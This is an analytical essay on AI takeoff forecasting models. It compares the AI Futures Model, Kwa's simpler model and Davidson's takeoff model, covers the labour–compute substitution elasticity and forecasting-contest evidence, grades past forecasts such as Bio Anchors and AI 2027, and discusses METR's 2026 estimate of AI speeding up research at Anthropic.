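*My picture of the present in AI*, which relies more on direct judgement, gives a lower figure of about 1.6 times for the speed-up of engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Engineering is the part of research where one would expect AI to help most.

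A later estimate offers a rough check on Kwa's. Kwa cites a suggestion that overall progress rises with the speed-up of researchers to the power 0.55, since progress also depends on chips. His 2.5-fold speed-up of researchers in the spring of 2026 would therefore speed up overall progress about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7, but from METR's report on Anthropic in the autumn, and in one version of their calculation they assumed only 1.2 for May. If that is right, Kwa's estimate was too high at the time, although Anthropic reached about that level within months.

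### Signs to look for

A model probably adds information if:

- someone has measured an input that strongly affects the answer, and a different measurement would have changed the conclusion
- the modeller fixed the inputs before seeing the output, or published an output that was unwelcome
- the calculation exposes a conflict between beliefs that people had held together
- the conclusion survives when someone replaces the simplification that critics doubt most
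- the model gives a low probability to something that could soon happen

It probably adds little if:

- reasonable inputs can produce almost any answer, and the modeller already had a favourite
- very different data would have led to nearly the same answer
- the most important input is a guess about something close to the answer itself
- the models that agree with it all contain the disputed assumption

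## Does more detail make a takeoff model better?

Jaffe and Sherburn could use their measurement of research taste because the AI Futures Model has a separate input for it. The model has 33 parameters, while Davidson and Houlden's has four. A model with more parts can represent more of what happens inside an AI company, but it also requires more numbers, and most of the numbers in the AI Futures Model are guesses.

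### The AI Futures Model's three stages

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The stage ends with an *automated coder*, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when this will happen, the forecasters extended METR's trend in time horizons and chose the horizon at which AI could do all the coding. Lifland's median for that horizon was 125 years of human work. The model uses the trend to convert the horizon into an amount of effective compute, then calculates when a company will have that much. Because the trend is measured against effective compute rather than time, the estimated date moves earlier if AI speeds up research and later if companies add chips more slowly.

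In the model, AI helps with coding before the milestone. The share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and people do the rest. The model then combines coding labour with chips to calculate how fast the company runs experiments.

The second stage automates research taste. Under the model's original settings, the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and the company replaces researchers as AI overtakes them, starting with the weakest, so average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human's taste and makes human researchers obsolete.

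In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The model defines this as a lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, that is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. The same two equations apply throughout:

research effort = taste × rate of experiments

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, and β again reflects how ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that coding labour and chips stop growing and only taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. On fixed chips, taste is proportional to S^m, so the growth rate of software is

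g = K · S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, which the modellers call a *taste-only singularity*. This is the same comparison as in Jones's equation, with m in place of λ. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's median inputs in December 2025 made each doubling take 20 percent longer than the last, so β was about a quarter larger than m. Takeoff can still be fairly quick when m is smaller than β, because the company keeps adding chips. With those inputs, the median time from automated coder to superintelligence was about five years.

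### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, who had written a summary of the AI Futures Model, found it very complex. He also thought it depended too much on time horizons. A single parameter, for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published a simpler version with eight parameters, the product of about 15 hours' work, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

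dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C·S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is the stock of chips, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so labour per remaining task is L/(1−f). This doubles the original amount when AI does half the tasks and multiplies it by a hundred when AI does 99 percent. But α, the exponent on labour, is small. If it is 0.2, a hundredfold rise in labour per remaining task multiplies research output by only 2.5, and growth in chips matters more.

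Kwa made three assumptions that he meant to be conservative: that time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially on their own, that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it, and that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. His model also assumes, as Davidson and Houlden's does, that labour can always make up for missing chips. This simplification instead makes the predicted dates earlier.

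The median date for AI to automate more than 99 percent of AI research was late 2032. In most runs, research output was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The parameter v, which governs how fast automation increases as AI improves, has a large effect on the date. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Raising the automated share of tasks, f, from 50 to 99 percent multiplies the odds f/(1−f) by 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). That factor is about 1,000 at the low end of the range and 240 million at the high end. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, this growth would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end.

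Kwa points out that his model reveals little about takeoff because it has no separate term for research taste. The input ranges also rule out an explosion in advance. When AI does nearly all the tasks, L/(1−f) grows in proportion to S^v, so software progress on fixed chips would accelerate only if α·v were larger than β. Within Kwa's ranges, α·v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so no run can accelerate through software alone. Testing whether research taste could change this requires the longer model or another like it.

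### Lifland's objection

Lifland liked the idea of relying less on time horizons, but thought the simple model was "implausibly confident" that 99 percent automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast. The forecast is narrow partly because he drew each input independently from a range with hard limits. By his analysis, the date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and ideas quickly get harder to find. Independent draws seldom combine the two, and the limits exclude more extreme values of either. A model with few parameters can thus produce a narrow spread of dates simply because it includes few of the ways the forecast could be wrong.

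Another commenter thought precise models tend to make people overconfident, and preferred wide uncertainty in the model itself. Kwa replied that modellers should not artificially widen a model's ranges to match their vaguer overall view, because the mismatch more likely reflects something the model omits. The modeller then has to decide whether adding it is worth the trouble.

Kwa and Lifland also disagreed about what to measure. Kwa preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and argued that even rough guesses about it counted against very late dates. In his simple model, an uplift of 1.6 in early 2026 would mean AI was doing about 37.5 percent of the work, since 1/(1 − 0.375) is 1.6. If AI had been doing at most 20 percent a year earlier, automation was rising fast enough to reach 95 percent after about four more years of similar growth in effective compute.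 Lifland answered that there was very little evidence about uplift, or about whether automation follows this kind of curve. He also corrected the 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the AI Futures Model's website, to 1.8. That change alone shortens Kwa's four years to 2.7, which supports Kwa's conclusion but also Lifland's doubts about the precision of such estimates.

They agreed that uplift might become the better measure by the end of 2026. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had made uplift the project's preferred method.

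### When splitting a quantity helps

Suppose a forecast is the product of several independent inputs, each known to within a factor of 3. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. With n inputs, the uncertainty of the product is a factor of about 3^√n, which is 9 for four inputs and 27 for nine. If all the errors point the same way, perhaps because one optimistic person estimated every input, the product can be wrong by a factor of 81 with four inputs and nearly 20,000 with nine.

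Splitting a quantity into parts helps only if the forecaster knows the parts better than the whole. If a forecaster can estimate the whole directly to within a factor of 10, splitting it into four independent parts helps only if they know each part to within a factor of about 3.2. With nine parts, they need to know each to within a factor of about 2.2.

This is a reason to distrust long chains of guesses, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how uncertain a model is, because parameters differ in how much they affect the answer. The AI Futures Project published an example in August 2026, a three-parameter model that gives results similar to its full one. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain from AI, doubles at a steady rate. If U is the uplift now, U* the uplift of an automated coder and D the doubling time, the wait is

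D · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in about May 2028. Using the full model's target of 32 adds less than four months, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the target. The other two inputs matter more. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, more than doubles the wait to about 44 months. The doubling time of three and a half months that the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff shortens it to 15 months.

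The change from time horizons to uplift is useful mainly because it avoids having to estimate how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace every programmer. Forecasters disagreed enormously about that. The change would have been an improvement even if it had added parameters.

Detail can also become useful later, as the separate term for research taste did once Jaffe and Sherburn had a measurement to put in it. Similarly, because the project chose to simulate training runs explicitly, it can now estimate how a policy that limits computing power would affect takeoff.

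Neither the long model nor the short one predicted how fast AI would speed up research in 2026. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the earliest dates, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. If one arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, Kwa's median was about five years too late. Kwa had taken the two models' rough agreement as a sign that the long model's conclusions were robust, but he had built the short model from parts of the long one.

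### Can labour replace chips?

A choice about a single equation can matter more than dozens of parameters. AI could soon supply an enormous amount of research labour, while the chips for experiments grow much more slowly. The effect on progress depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Let L be research labour and K the chips for experiments. A common formula for research effort is

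F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on chips. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the simple blend that Davidson and Houlden used. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows, chips stay fixed and γ is one half.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.87 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
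| 1,000 times | 2 times | 13 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 43 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 87 times | unlimited | unlimited |

The choice of σ hardly matters for a tenfold increase in labour, but it changes the answer by a factor of more than 100,000 for a millionfold increase. Data from companies that employ only people can hardly distinguish between values of σ where the choice matters most, because no company has ever increased its labour a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same.

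In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion. In the notation of Jones's equation, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1−γ)·λ > β, because only labour's share of λ counts. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and an explosion requires β to be negative. Ideas would then get easier to find as software improves, and human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

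Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying far more computing per employee. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the ratio of computing to staff should rise by σ percent. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips, and an intelligence explosion is plausible if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

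Their other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it replaces the quantity of chips with the number of such experiments a company can afford. Computing became cheaper over the period, but the largest training runs grew so much that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. This specification gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips, and there would be no software intelligence explosion.

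Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so it cannot respond to prices. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Getting the ratio wrong would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may have changed.

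The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, it fell to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below 1, so by their own conditions it would rule out an explosion unless β is negative. (The statistical uncertainty is large enough for the true value to be above 1.)

Whitfill and Wu's conditions also concern only what happens in the limit. The AI Futures Model's median estimate for σ is about 0.87. A value just below 1 rules out unlimited growth from labour alone, but in the table it still allows an increase of up to 87 times, which would feel like an explosion to people living through it. The model's forecasters are very unsure of this limit, and their 90 percent range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times.

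The AI Futures Model allows a taste-only singularity despite this limit because its equation for research effort multiplies the rate of experiments by taste. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, however few chips there are. If the modellers had counted taste as better labour inside the formula for F, the limit would have applied to taste too, and no improvement in taste could have kept progress accelerating. Treating taste as a multiplier is reasonable, since a good researcher does get more from the same experiments, but this choice determines whether the model can produce a taste-only singularity.

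Chan and colleagues say the evidence on chips is mixed. They think how much chips limit progress depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full scale. But they can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and AI might get better at it. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, better extrapolation would give a company more useful experiments from the same chips, so chips would limit progress less.

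Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better ones. AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, perhaps using AI for the labour to save money. They could also ask managers, at lower cost, how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, σ is low. Such a survey would still cover only modest changes in labour, but it would improve takeoff models more than adding another dozen guessed parameters.

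### Simple and complex methods in forecasting contests

Researchers in other fields have compared simple and complex methods on forecasts whose outcomes are known. In a 2015 review, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. None of the papers found, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, complexity increased forecast errors by 27 percent on average. Green and Armstrong had long advocated simple methods. They counted a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand it. By that standard, Kwa's model is much simpler than the AI Futures Model, though perhaps still not simple.

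The best-known tests are the contests that the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. Contestants receive the past values of many data series, such as sales or industrial output, and forecast values that the organisers hold back. In the first contest, with 1,001 series, sophisticated methods did not generally beat simple ones. In the third, published in 2000 with 3,003 series, the most successful method was nearly the same as *exponential smoothing* (an average that gives recent values more weight) with a trend added. Complex methods did badly because they have more parameters to estimate from each short series, so they often fit noise.

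More complex methods won the fourth and fifth contests. The fourth, in 2018, had 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and his errors were nearly 10 percent smaller than those of a benchmark that averaged three simple methods. The entries that used only machine learning did worse than that benchmark. In the fifth contest, in 2020, the task was to forecast sales at Walmart, and machine learning dominated. The winner's errors were more than 20 percent smaller than those of the best simple benchmark, although only about one team in thirteen beat that benchmark.

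The complex methods won because they could learn from thousands of related series at once. One product's sales history is too short to show how demand responds to a holiday or a price cut, but the histories of thousands of products together contain enough examples. The contestants could also test their methods on past data before submitting a forecast.

Takeoff modellers have neither advantage. They have no earlier takeoffs to learn from, and Kwa doubts that anyone could usefully test his model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then. Takeoff modelling therefore lacks the condition that made complexity useful in the contests, which is some reason to be wary of takeoff models with many parameters.

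The forecasting contests give much less reason to prefer a simple extrapolation. Nearly all the series in them continued to behave roughly as they had before, and smoothing and trend lines work best under those conditions. If AI research by AI changes the trend, exponential smoothing will miss the change until it shows up in the data, so a forecaster who wants to allow for it has to include AI's effect on AI research in some form.

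The contests apply more directly to the ordinary data series that takeoff models use as inputs, such as growth in chips, company revenue and coding uplift, which are updated every few months. Forecasters could record what the three-parameter model and the full AI Futures Model each predict for uplift six months ahead, and after several rounds they would know whether the extra detail had reduced the errors. Good results on these short-term forecasts would still not show which model better predicts the period after AI takes over the research.

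## How past AI forecasts of each kind turned out

Many AI forecasts can already be partly checked because they contain intermediate figures, such as yearly growth in computing, that researchers have since measured. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows how far off the predicted dates were, but we can compare them with what well-informed people expect today. That is a weaker test, since today's forecasts may be wrong too.

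### One wrong number in Biological Anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model with what happened. He uses Epoch AI measurements that John Crox assembled in 2025 for a report card on Davidson's takeoff model, which used similar inputs. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she roughly foresaw the data-centre boom. She made a smaller mistake in ignoring the possibility that companies would train each model for longer. Her large mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, when they improved by a factor of about 3.

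The 30 percent came mainly from one paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition models, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 system. The newest needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, which meant that the computing needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. Later research suggested that the test would instead understate progress, because measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the gains.

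Alexander estimates that the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. The time this takes depends on the growth rate, as follows.

| Assumption about growth | Growth per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| The same, with the paper's 16-month halving time | 4.7 times | 18 |
| The same, with measured algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
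| All inputs as measured | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for more than eight of the ten years between the first row and the last. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for over three and a half of those years, so her judgement made a poor estimate worse. She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

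### Does the corrected forecast vindicate the structure?

Alexander reports that Crox got a prediction of AGI in 2030 by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. He takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting one or two numbers would have turned a forecast that was decades late into one that looked prescient.

AI improved mainly through larger training runs and more efficient algorithms, as the model assumed. The biological estimates that critics mocked had little effect on the forecast date, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The date barely changes if we keep only the estimate based on the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days.

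But faster growth alone moved Davidson's date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change, to 2030, came from lowering the estimate of the computing AGI requires from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. Crox dropped the comparison with biology and instead estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then worked out how much further they had to go. The 2030 forecast depends about as much on this new guess about present AI as on Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander thinks 2030 is a good answer because it matched what other people expected in early 2026, but that agreement doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

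Cotra's model deserves credit for its structure, which identified quantities worth tracking and let Crox and Alexander find the mistake afterwards, but not for its probabilities. It gave AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as the median forecaster expected when Alexander wrote. Two years after the report appeared, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had called it overconfident because it used single fixed values for important inputs, including the pace of algorithmic progress. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed.

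The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He mostly blamed the assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, would continue. Most of the error came instead from the forecast of algorithmic progress, which he mentioned almost as an aside, and the Moore's law assumption caused no trouble. So two readers arguing in ordinary prose came closer to the weak point than the model's own sensitivity checks did, but only because Cotra had written the number down.

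### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 report came with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. It keeps Cotra's comparison between the computing AGI requires and the computing developers can afford, and adds the work AI does before AGI arrives. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of the time, and that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would take one ten-thousandth as many. He called this ratio the *effective FLOP gap*.

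As the simulation moves forward in time, AI takes over each task once a training run is large enough for it, and people move to the tasks that remain. Once AI can do 6 percent of cognitive work, investors start spending much more on chips and research. The model uses equations like Jones's to calculate how much the extra money and AI labour speed up hardware and software research. This faster research makes the next training run larger still.

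Based on Davidson's best guesses, AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them in about 2040. He estimated a 25 percent chance that takeoff would take less than one year, a 50 percent chance of less than three years and an 80 percent chance of less than ten, assuming AGI arrives this century.

The three-year takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows. Crox put that growth at about 2.5-fold a year in the original model, lower than the figure in Alexander's comparison. At 2.5-fold a year, a factor of 10,000 takes ten years, and the surge of money and AI labour has to shorten that to three or four. At the 12-fold growth that Crox took from Epoch AI, the same factor takes 3.7 years without any surge. Davidson also found that if AGI needed only about 10^31 operations, the chance of a takeoff in under a year would rise from 25 to 40 percent. The errors that made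 his date for AGI too late probably also made the takeoff he forecast too slow.

A critic who read the model's code found a different kind of problem. Let T be the computing that AGI requires and G the effective FLOP gap. By definition, AI that can do 20 percent of tasks requires T/G. The code sets the requirement for 5 percent of tasks at

T / G^(9.5/7)

Suppose the hardest tasks turn out to need 1,000 times more computing than expected, while the 20 percent level stays the same. Both T and G rise 1,000-fold, so T/G does not change. But the requirement for 5 percent falls by a factor of 1,000^(2.5/7), or about 12. In the model, investors therefore wake up about two and a half years earlier because the hardest tasks have become harder. This result comes from a formula that Davidson seems to have chosen partly for convenience, not from anything about AI, and it disappeared when the critic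 rewrote a few lines.

Davidson claimed as a general finding that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner. The critic pointed out that this holds in the simulation if one widens the gap and changes nothing else, but that in reality whatever slows takeoff might also delay AGI. A shortage of good data, for example, could do both. More broadly, the critic wanted a separate argument that the equations combine their inputs the way the real world does, and found none in the report. Davidson read a draft of the critique and helped improve it.

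The critic was right about the code and the missing argument, but neither caused the forecast's known errors. Crox kept the original curve and judged that its shape made little difference to his dates. The inputs that moved the forecast by a decade were growth rates and the amount of computing that AGI requires, and anyone could have changed those without editing the code.

### The extrapolations people remember

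In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, which turned out to be wrong. In 1999, he used the same general approach and predicted 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, similarly extrapolated computing power and predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with most people's predictions at the time.

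Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look good now, but a fair assessment of their method also has to count Moravec's forecasts of 2010 and, later, 2040. If AGI arrives around 2028, the first will have been 18 years too early and the second 12 years too late. Supporters can fairly say that forecasts this far off are still more accurate than the view that AGI was centuries away or impossible.

The list is also a problem because people compiled it after the late 2020s had become a popular forecast. If twenty people each picked a year of this century at random, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one pick fell within any given five-year span. A fair test would need every extrapolation published around 2000, including those that nobody now has a reason to quote. The same is true of arguments in prose, where far more people have made predictions and fewer gave a year.

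### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In his objections to Biological Anchors, Yudkowsky predicted that some new approach to AI would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant and that AGI would arrive sooner than she expected. According to Alexander, no such approach had appeared by early 2026. Progress did speed up in 2024, when developers began to have models reason at length before answering, but Alexander does not think this is the kind of new approach Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky never said what would count, so his supporters and critics can judge his prediction differently on the same facts.

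Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date has done better. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, so AGI should come sooner either way. The existing methods turned out to work quickly. The argument needed only one of the two possibilities to come true, which made it robust, but "well before 2050" is also a much easier target than 2030. The argument can't be scored because Yudkowsky declined to give probabilities, whereas Cotra's 50 percent for AGI by 2052 will earn 0.25 under the squared-error rule if AGI arrives by then.

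In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, while Christiano settled on about 8 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems.

If we take the two figures as exact, the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view of this kind of question a probability of two thirds. If AI had not won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, and the reader would have raised the probability of Christiano's view only from 50 to 52 percent. Christiano had acknowledged in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is the same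 factor of 2.

The winning forecast was only slightly more accurate, because both men thought the event unlikely. Their squared errors were 0.71 and 0.85, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Christiano had also given AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025, and neither system solved that problem, the sixth, that July.

Other evidence seems to favour Christiano. He had expected weak AI systems to have a major impact on the world, while Yudkowsky had expected very little. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was earning revenue at a rate of about $20 billion a year. But neither had said how many dollars would make an impact "major", so nobody can calculate a ratio as they can for the medal. The olympiad forecast was just as informal, and is easier to grade only because the two men agreed on an event and a deadline and each wrote down a probability.

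### AI 2027 after its first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave *AI 2027* a grade of 65 percent for its 2025 predictions, which is an average of very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, so progress ran at about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

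The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the average.

A separate survey asked forecasters for their own predictions for 2025. Like the scenario, they overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, predicting 88 percent by the end of the year when the result was 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while the scenario's revenue forecast was more accurate.

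The forecast most relevant to takeoff, how much AI speeds up research, was the hardest to grade. The estimated speed-up fell behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, but mainly because its authors lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, the forecast's starting point. Existing measurements disagreed. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In a later survey at Anthropic, the median technical employee reported coding twice as fast with AI.

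Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to revise the date of the scenario's takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. The grade described 2025 well enough but was a poor basis for forecasting 2026. Within months, the AI Futures Project was again moving its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from 2028 to 2030 during 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was back at mid-2028, and since November he has expected coding to be automated by the end of 2027.

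Forecasts should change with new evidence, and a good deal of it appeared in 2026. But a forecaster who moves a predicted date two years later and then more than two years earlier, all within about eighteen months, was probably too sure of each date in between. The published ranges were wide, but the medians people quoted made the forecasts seem much more certain.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

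METR's November 2026 assessment is the first serious outside check on what these forecasts say about AI speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

The central estimate of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

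Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR was less sure how much to attribute to AI. Its guess of about 80 percent applies to the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

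The pace of AI progress nearly doubled once before, because of a new training method and apparently without much help from AI systems doing research, so a second doubling does not by itself show that AI is now improving AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, again driven by reasoning models. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent pace is double a rate that was already fast.

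*AI 2027* had AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's 1.9 looks like a perfect hit, but it measures something else. The scenario's figure covers software research alone, while METR's covers overall progress, which also depends on larger training runs. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress to AI. If software supplies half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, software must be advancing s times as fast, where

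0.5 + 0.5s = 1.7

so s is 2.4. By this reckoning the world is ahead of the scenario, less than a year after its authors had graded it as running behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts the lead at several months.

Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, extends the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled, software must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for doubt about AI's share. She assumes that labour and chips for experiments matter equally, so research speeds up with the square root of labour, and researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this figure to about 10 because ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of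 about 12. A simple extrapolation of the acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but the 10 depends heavily on the conversion. Under the rule Kwa cited, where overall progress rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55, researchers would need to work only 3.5 times as fast to double progress. Staff reports have also been misleading before, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

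### Which forecasts this tests

Quantitative forecasts of the early acceleration did badly against METR's estimate. The AI Futures Project had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4 percent chance, even with its most aggressive inputs. Crox's updated version of Davidson's model, which looked good on the date of AGI, predicted that AI would be able to do about a fifth of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 but that the overall pace of progress would barely change. In his central scenario, the pace picked up only in 2028, once AI could do more than 80 percent of those tasks. Christiano's argument that mediocre AI researchers come before superb ones fits METR's finding, but it gave no date, so it would have fit the same finding equally well in 2024 or 2035.

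The estimate also bears on the dispute over whether labour can replace chips. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5 and they had equal weight, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which is too little to make software improve 2.4 times as fast. This is some evidence against chips being such a tight bottleneck, but it is far from decisive. Anthropic also had more chips for experiments, AI may have helped researchers choose better experiments, and at METR's low figure of 1.3, software need only be improving 1.6 times as fast.

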